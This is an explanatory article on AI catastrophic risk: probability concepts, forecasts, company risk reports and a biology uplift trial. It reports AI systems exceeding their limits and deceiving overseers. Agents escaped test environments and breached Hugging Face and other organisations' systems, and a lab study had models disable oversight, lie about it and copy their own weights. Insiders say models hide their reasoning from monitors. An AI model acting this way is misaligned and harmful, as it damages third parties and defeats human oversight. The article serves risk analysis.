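# Why the Risk of an AI Catastrophe Is Hard to Quantify and Depends on Preparation

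## What does it mean to call AI a long-term catastrophic risk?

An AI catastrophe is a worldwide disaster that artificial intelligence (AI) causes or makes possible. None has happened, but researchers, AI companies and governments study the possibility, and they disagree widely about how likely it is. One view is that the chance of a catastrophe is low now but may grow as AI systems become more capable. On this view, nobody can state the chance precisely, and it depends partly on what people do beforehand, from safety research to emergency plans.

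All three parts appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in its discussion of one kind of catastrophe, the loss of human control over AI systems. A team led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the report in February 2026 with guidance from over 100 experts. The team judged that current systems lack the capabilities to cause such a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, that expert opinion on its likelihood varies greatly, and that managing it "could require substantial advance preparation despite existing uncertainties". The evidence behind that judgement dates from before December 2025 and may be out of date, because the field changes quickly.

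People often accept all the parts together, but a person can accept one and reject another. Someone who thinks today's systems are already dangerous rejects the claim that the risk is low, but may still agree that nobody can put a number on it and that preparation helps. A forecaster who trusts well-run prediction tournaments might agree that the risk is low and growing, but think it can be measured. Others doubt that preparation matters much, either because they expect AI to be safe without special effort or because they expect every safeguard to fail.

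There is some tension between calling the chance of catastrophe low and saying that nobody can state it. Both claims can be true because "low" is only a rough claim. Someone may have good reason to think a probability is below a few percent without being able to choose between 0.01% and 1%. But the less anyone knows about the probability, the harder it is to defend even the rough claim.

### Where the argument comes from

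Worries about machines escaping human control go back to Alan Turing and other founders of computing, but the argument in its present form owes more to a later literature on threats to humanity as a whole. SJ Beard and Emile P. Torres, in a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024), trace the start of that literature as a unified field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom's list of ways the world might end included a "badly programmed superintelligence", a machine far more intelligent than people that has been given the wrong goals by its makers. He argued that people have to act before disasters of this kind happen, because nobody gets to learn from the first one.

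The philosopher Toby Ord developed this theme in his book *The Precipice*. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that humanity's technological power has grown exponentially while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all".

Beard and Torres criticise the early work for relying on moral commitments that few people share, such as the view that humanity should bring vast numbers of future people into existence. The three-part argument does not depend on those commitments, because the death of a tenth of humanity would be terrible on almost any moral view, and claims about probability are not moral claims.

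Official bodies took up the subject gradually. Finland's foreign ministry funded the Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), a policy report covering AI alongside nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In December 2022 the US Congress ordered a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk. The law, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, includes emerging technologies among the threats. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England started the series of reports that Bengio leads. In July 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* listed assessing loss-of-control risk as a separate research priority.

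### What counts as a catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasters often set the threshold at more than 10% of all people within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) uses a looser definition, quoted by ScienceAlert, which includes deaths of about a tenth of the world's population and also events that "have a comparable impact". Very few such events have occurred. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's people and may have killed one in ten worldwide. The influenza pandemic of 1918 reached almost everywhere and killed a few percent of the world's population.

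An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Writers word the idea differently. Bostrom's definition covers any outcome that would end intelligent life that began on Earth, or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Ord's, which Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity?*, is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* compares definitions based on extinction, lost value and lost potential, and finds several subtleties in making the value-based ones exact. The American statute avoids this difficulty by counting only extinction.

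The Black Death may have been a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one, because civilisation in Europe did not collapse and humanity kept its future. An existential catastrophe could also happen without mass death. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people could permanently lose their influence over the course of civilisation while staying alive and even prosperous. Two people who give different odds of "an AI catastrophe" may therefore be answering different questions, and the wording of a survey can change its results.

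The definitions also require different levels of proof. Sudden extinction cannot be more probable than a global catastrophe, since anything that kills everyone within five years also kills more than 10% of people. Someone arguing that AI would cause extinction has to explain why attempts to intervene would fail and why no scattered population would survive or adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step on such a path is not evidence for the whole path.

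### Misuse and loss of control

Most discussion of how AI could cause a catastrophe concerns two routes. One is misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm, for example to develop a biological weapon. The AI system may work exactly as its makers intended. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

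Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to Bengio's team, the systems must have capabilities that could defeat human oversight, they must tend to use those capabilities in harmful ways, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do damage. The systems need not hate humanity. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligent machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Loss of control can also overlap with deliberate misuse, since a person might instruct an AI system to undermine human control.

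Slower routes exist too, such as a gradual loss of human influence as people hand more and more decisions to AI systems.

### What a probability means here

In everyday use, a probability is often a frequency. An insurer, for example, can estimate the chance of a house fire by dividing the number of fires in a city by the number of houses. Frequencies can help estimate even the risk of human extinction, as long as the causes are natural. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards had carried a 1% chance of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving them all would be 0.99 to the power of 2,000, or about two in a billion. At 0.1% a century, it would be about 14%, so our survival would not be remarkable. Ord infers from this record that the natural risk should be below about 1 in 1,000 per century.

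Capable AI systems have existed for only a few years, so there is no long record of how often they cause catastrophes. A probability of AI catastrophe is instead a credence, a measure of how strongly a person believes it will happen. Bostrom illustrates the difference with the first test of an atomic bomb, which some people feared would ignite the atmosphere. Physics rules that out, so in one sense the risk was zero. But the people who had to decide whether to run the test did not know this, and for them the risk was real. Similarly, learning later that AI could never have caused a catastrophe would not show that today's concern was unreasonable.

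Well-informed people can assign very different probabilities to the same event. Bostrom writes that President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of nuclear war with the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even", while the mathematician John von Neumann, who helped shape American nuclear strategy, reportedly thought such a war was certain. The fact that no such war happened is strong evidence against von Neumann's view but much weaker evidence against Kennedy's estimate, because an event with a one-in-three chance usually doesn't happen.

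A forecast may also be conditional on something else being true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it is not, and thinks rapid progress is 30% likely. The forecaster's unconditional probability is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1%, or 3.7%. All three percentages for catastrophe reflect the same person's views, and a headline could report any of them. Forecasts may also depend on assumptions about human behaviour. If a forecaster assumes that governments and companies will carry on as they do now, the estimate will usually be higher than if the forecaster allows for their response as the danger grows.

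### Annual and cumulative risk

Every such number needs a period of time attached. Annual risk is the probability that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability that it happens at least once over a longer period. To get from one to the other, start with the chance of escaping. If h1 is the annual risk in the first year, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − h1. The chance of getting through n years is the product of the yearly chances, and whatever remains is the cumulative risk:

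1 − (1 − h1)(1 − h2)...(1 − hn)

The formula can also convert a long-term risk into an annual one. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) takes its headline from Ord's best-known estimate, a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes within 100 years. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year. The annual figure sounds negligible and the 100-year figure alarming, but both describe the same risk. As the Global Priorities Project put it, "small probabilities accumulate". Under the U.S. Code's *Report required*, the federal assessment must include expert estimates of cumulative catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years.

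The long-term risk depends heavily on whether the annual risk stays level or rises. The table shows two hypothetical risks over 25 years. Both start at 0.1% a year, but one stays there while the other doubles every five years. Nobody has measured the starting rate or the growth rate for AI.

| Years | Annual risk, constant | Cumulative risk, constant | Annual risk, doubling | Cumulative risk, doubling |
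|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 6–10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 11–15 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 16–20 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 7.2% |
| 21–25 | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.6% | 14.4% |

After 25 years, the total chance of a catastrophe is about 2.5% if the risk stays constant and about 14% if it doubles every five years. (If the rate climbs smoothly instead of jumping every five years, the total is about 19%.) Half of the 14% falls in the last five years. The two cases are identical for the first five years, and after ten the chance that no catastrophe has happened is 99% with constant risk and 98.5% with doubling risk. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence of which path the world is on.

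If people prepared well enough to hold the rising risk in the table at 0.2% a year from the sixth year onwards, the total after 25 years would be about 4.4%.

### What "long-term" means

"Long-term" can mean that the danger lies decades away. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used the idea in roughly this sense in 2016, when they warned that biotechnology could produce pathogens far worse than natural ones, while AI could cause massive disruption "in the longer run" (quoted in BioEdge). The word can also mean that a danger builds up over time. Their 2016 publication also drew on this idea by separating threats that could strike at any moment from those that may be unlikely today but could become more significant, IFLScience reported.

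The length of the period affects how much people disagree. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of two groups of forecasters, one concerned about AI and one sceptical. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe differed by roughly 20 percentage points. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. The comparison is not exact, because the thousand-year question counted major declines in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Even so, the sceptics evidently did not think AI harmless, and much of their doubt seems to be about how soon the harm would come and what form it would take.

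The three-part argument relies only on the idea of build-up, that the annual risk may rise as AI systems become more capable. It doesn't depend on a date, so people can accept it whether they expect AI to surpass human abilities within three years or in sixty. The risk can also build up quickly. If the rate in the example doubled every year instead of every five years, it would reach 1.6% in year five instead of year twenty-one.

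## Is the risk of an AI catastrophe low today?

At the end of 2025, the most authoritative answer was that the risk was low, at least for loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio's team, based this judgement on the three factors needed for loss of control: capability, propensity and the deployment environment.

To escape human control, an AI system would have to deceive the people monitoring it, carry out long plans without help, and keep running while people tried to shut it down. Researchers had already seen crude versions of these abilities in the laboratory. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In the same study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. But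 AI agents, which act on their own, still lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud computing companies require. Loss of control would require several such abilities to work together over a long period in the real world, and Bengio's team judged that the systems of 2025 were not capable of this.

Propensity matters because a system that could escape might never try. It might try if someone instructed it to, or if it were misaligned, meaning it tended to act against the intentions of its developers or users. Misalignment can arise when training rewards the wrong thing. In one experiment, training on human feedback made models better at convincing people that the models' answers were correct, but didn't make the answers more accurate. A model can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was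 always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

The deployment environment includes how important the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot has little opportunity to copy itself, while an agent with access to cloud computers has much more. People have more direct control over this factor than over the other two.

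A catastrophe requires all three conditions, so the absence of any one keeps the risk down. By early 2026, researchers had already found misaligned behaviour and companies were giving agents more access, so the main reason to think the risk was low was that AI systems had limited capabilities. Events later that year tested whether those capabilities were still limited enough to keep the risk low.

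### The break-outs of 2026

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was measuring how well the models could hack, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect their full ability. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, which drove most of the attack, was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. They were trying to solve their test problems, and in the process got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet.

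The attack involved more than 17,600 hacking actions, according to an analysis by Hugging Face, the victim, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models that its users download, and it detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI was slower, noticing suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended. It later acknowledged that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

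Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe.

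These events weaken the argument from capability. The OpenAI agents kept up an operation for days, communicated with one another and defeated the controls meant to contain them, all of which is hard to reconcile with the view that agents lose track of long tasks. The events still fell well short of loss of control, since OpenAI began containing the agents the day after it noticed them.

The evidence on propensity is mixed. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted freedom for its own sake. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the company's incidents partly to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Bostrom's imaginary machine, which destroys the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, has the same fault on a much larger scale.

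The companies largely created this environment themselves by turning off safeguards and failing to seal the tests. Companies can fix such mistakes, which is somewhat reassuring. But the failures are also concerning because they happened at two leading developers, in tests meant to make their models safer.

### What "low" can mean

People can agree on all these facts and still argue about whether the risk is low, because they use the word in different ways.

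A "low" risk can mean a small annual probability. Someone who puts the chance of a global catastrophe from AI in the coming year at 0.1% would probably call it low.

Calling the risk low can also mean that it is small enough to accept. A 0.1% annual chance of an event that kills 800 million people amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on what AI offers in return, who bears the risk and whether they had any say in it, so two people who agree on the 0.1% figure could still disagree about whether to continue developing AI.

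Finally, the absence of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is low. ChatGPT made AI systems of this kind widely popular four years ago. If the annual risk had been 5% since then, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for all four years would still have been 0.95^4, or about 81%. The record so far therefore rules out only very large risks, and it comes from systems weaker than today's.

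### How Anthropic rates its own models

Some AI companies now publish assessments of whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic's are the most detailed of those reviewed by outsiders, and they show the company becoming less confident that the risk is low. In 2025 it described the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage human interests as "very low but not negligible", according to *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In June 2026 Anthropic still rated the alignment risk of its new models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as "very low".

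Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that the company also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though again no higher than "low". The company had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content.

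Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the "low" rating for misalignment with a chain of claims. The models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. The expected harm from known misalignment is low, and severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed is very unlikely. If something does go wrong, safeguards will probably limit the damage. Anthropic says the argument could fail if models have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes, recognise tests more often than it thinks, or change suddenly as they grow.

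Ratings like these mix up different senses of "low". They use words instead of numbers, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand. They also lead to decisions about what is acceptable. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

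The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's assessment of both absolute risk and marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to that from other companies' models. Marginal risk can be low even when absolute risk is high. If ten companies each had a model capable of causing a disaster, withdrawing one would barely reduce the total risk, so every company could truthfully call its own marginal risk low. Mowshowitz also objected that Anthropic's report left cyberattacks out of its main threats.

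METR has more than once reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about the danger that AI takes over research and development, including research on AI itself. In May 2026 METR agreed that this risk was very low for models up to Claude Opus 4.6, but found that Anthropic had not shown it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the published evidence alone. METR's own tests helped persuade it, as did the lack of any public report of the model automating a whole field of research.

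In August Anthropic rated this risk as "low", though ai.rud.is noted that it was less confident than before because its best task-based tests no longer registered improvements in the models. The most recent outside assessment is METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was partly about how to describe the amount by which AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Markus Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators.

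Outsiders can check only part of this. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment rating separately in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only the company's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, although it made no redactions. METR's agreement is still stronger evidence than the company's word alone, because METR has criticised the argument even when it accepted the conclusion.

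### Models the public cannot use

METR's "low" rating applies to the models of mid-July, and by December the leading companies had stronger ones. Most people also don't use the most capable models. Fable 5, the general-use version of Anthropic's model, has extra safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's staff also made heavy use of an internal "Model 2" for coding. It was apparently more powerful than Mythos 5, and the company had no plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged its Astra model to have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers.

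Keeping a model inside a company makes misuse harder because fewer people can access it, but it does much less to prevent loss of control. An internal model may run with fewer safeguards and work on the company's own systems, and an internal prototype led the attack on Hugging Face.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Madison Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

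OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

This is hard to weigh because the sources are anonymous and the article contains no test results that outsiders could examine. A model can also be too dangerous to release because it would help criminals break into computers, which is serious but far from a global catastrophe. Still, the gap between public and internal models is real. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. A risk assessment that covers only public models will miss any dangers that come with the stronger internal ones.

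### A trial of AI help with biology

Assessing the risk of misuse requires separate evidence. The most carefully tested concern is that AI could help people without scientific training make a biological weapon.

Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, with all the materials they needed but minimal instructions. Everyone could use the internet, and one randomly assigned group could also use several language models from the summer of 2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The participants worked on three core tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus commonly used in laboratories.

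AI made no measurable difference. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group with only the internet. If the groups were about equal in size, that is four people against five. With so few successes, the result is imprecise, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about a fifth of the internet-only success rate to nearly three times that rate. The trial counts against the idea that mid-2025 models made novices five times as successful, but it could easily have missed a doubling of their success rate.

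Forecasters had expected AI to help much more than it did. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before they knew the outcome. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. Virologists overestimated most, with medians of 30% and 40%, although the groups were small and the differences between them uncertain.

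The same people estimated the chance that a human-caused outbreak, accidental or deliberate, would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028. Their median was 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% among the 65 who answered again after seeing the result. A global catastrophe would have to kill at least about 8,000 times as many people, and the question included accidents unrelated to AI. These forecasts therefore imply that the annual probability of an AI-assisted biological catastrophe is well below 0.2%.

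This evidence does not settle whether the risk is low with the models of late 2026, which are much more capable. The trial also tested novices, so it did not measure how much AI would help someone with laboratory training. The forecasters did not expect rapid change. They predicted that 7% of an AI-assisted group would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. But their median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7% if a new trial found a large effect, with 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without.

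### Is the risk still low?

Those who think the risk is no longer low rely mainly on the break-outs, the pace of progress inside the companies and what insiders say. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

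In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues from METR's November findings that AI may be less than a year away from improving itself without human help, and that this would probably kill everyone. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who interprets the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

These warnings deserve attention because they come partly from people who have seen evidence the public has not. But they are mostly about systems that do not exist yet. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of catastrophe from 2027 through 2030. Spread evenly, that is about 2.6% a year, which few people would call low. If they expect the danger to come from much stronger models, though, they will put most of the 10% in the later years, and might agree with METR about the models of July 2026.

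The case that the risk is still low relies more on what existing systems have done. The known break-outs caused limited damage, and people stopped them. Anthropic's search of hundreds of millions of transcripts found nothing worse. The biology trial found no benefit to novices. METR had access to private evidence and was willing to criticise the company, but still judged the catastrophic risk from automated research to be low. To cause a catastrophe this year, a system would have to go far beyond these incidents, either by withstanding a determined effort to stop it or by helping someone kill on an enormous scale.

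This is the stronger case for models already in public use, if "low" means a small probability over the next year. It is weaker for the companies' internal models, because the companies hold most of the evidence and their own tests are becoming less able to measure progress. It also doesn't establish that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI didn't notice that anything was wrong until six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and a more capable system could do far more damage in that time.

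## Why would the risk grow as AI becomes more capable?

Limited capability was the main reason to think the risk was low in 2025, and that reason weakens as AI improves. But the risk grows only if new capabilities help people or AI systems do serious harm more than they help everyone else prevent it. A better chess program, for example, threatens nobody, and a better virus scanner makes people safer.

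### How capability could turn into harm

People who want to kill a great many others usually lack the skill to do it. An AI system that supplies some of that skill could greatly increase the number of people able to act. Suppose, using made-up figures, that 10,000 people know how to carry out some kind of attack and that one person in a million would want to. If skill and intent are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.01, and it rises to 10 if AI brings the skill within reach of 10 million people. An attacker would still need materials and money and would have to avoid the police. The biology trial also suggests that access to a model does not quickly turn a novice into a laboratory scientist, at least with the models of mid-2025.

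Mistakes do more damage when an AI agent works longer on its own. Suppose a programmer reviews an agent's work each time it finishes a task. If the tasks grow from one hour of human work to eight, the programmer reviews the same amount of work once instead of eight times, and an early error has longer to spread. A bad goal also matters more in an agent that can plan over days and pursue it through many steps than in one that can only fix single bugs.

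Useful systems also tend to get more access. An assistant that drafts emails is more useful if it can send them, and an agent that writes code is more useful if it can run the code on a company's servers. Each permission may be sensible on its own, but access then rises along with capability, and both are among the factors needed for loss of control. Revenue gives a rough idea of how quickly people are adopting AI at work, though it doesn't show what permissions they grant. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. It was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd wrote in 2026.

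Competition could shorten testing, because a company that delays a release bears the losses alone, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Governments add to the pressure. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). Such rhetoric doesn't prove that anyone skipped a test, but there is better evidence that outside testers struggle to keep up. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one model takes at least one to two weeks, and METR had not yet measured several recent ones. However, OpenAI's new safety requirements may slow its releases despite this competition.

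Finally, the faster AI advances, the less time there is to adapt. Laws, technical standards and emergency plans often take years to prepare, so they may address systems that companies have already replaced.

### How fast capabilities are improving

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR's researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

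Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows about threefold in a year, compared with tenfold at the newer pace. If a government takes two years to pass a law, the time horizon grows about 11-fold in the meantime at the older pace and 100-fold at the newer one.

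A 27-hour time horizon does not mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR also compares the model with a skilled newcomer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already working on the project.

Models do worse when a task requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons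 were 33 times as long as OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times as long as Google's data indicated.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their current level. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time depends more on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Equal multiples may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are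 tenfold increases.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace of AI progress could increase if AI does more of the work of improving AI. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that this has begun. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

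The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many test results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident the acceleration was not explained by faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

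Doubling the overall pace of AI progress may require a much larger increase in research labour. Capability depends on both computing power and software efficiency. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that if computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Improving software takes both labour and computer experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental computing power. If experimental computing power is fixed, doubling the output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra rounds nine up to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research is faster.

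Anthropic's staff informally estimated a 12-fold boost, which is close. But Cotra had no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally.

### What forecasters expect from rapid progress

These measurements don't give the probability of a catastrophe. The best source on how faster progress would affect that probability is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June.

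The institute asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's answers. The last two columns convert them into annual risks, assuming the risk added in each period is spread evenly and the first period runs from mid-2026 to the end of 2030.

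| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Annual risk in the period, slow | Annual risk in the period, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.02% | 0.22% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

The institute's headline figure, a fivefold increase, is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is much higher. The gap widens from 0.92 percentage points in 2030 to 8 in 2100.

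The estimated annual risk is higher with rapid progress in every period, which fits the argument. More surprisingly, the annual risk with rapid progress stays at about 0.2% until 2050 and then halves, rather than continuing to rise. Perhaps the experts expect the danger to be greatest while the world is adjusting to very capable AI, and to fall if people get through that period. However, the medians for different dates may come from different people, so they don't necessarily describe anyone's view of the whole century.

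These conditional forecasts don't show that speed causes the extra risk. Suppose a race between governments speeds up progress and also makes a catastrophe more likely because each side cuts corners, while speed itself does no harm. Say the chance of catastrophe is 10% with a race and 1% without one, and a race occurs in 90% of rapid-progress worlds and 10% of slow ones. The chance of catastrophe is then 9.1% in rapid-progress worlds and 1.9% in slow ones, a ratio of nearly five. In this example, slowing AI down without ending the race would not reduce the risk.

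In their written answers, optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk by leaving policy and society less time to adapt. They may be right, but their agreement is only evidence of what they believe, since nobody has observed both a world with slow progress and one with rapid progress and compared them.

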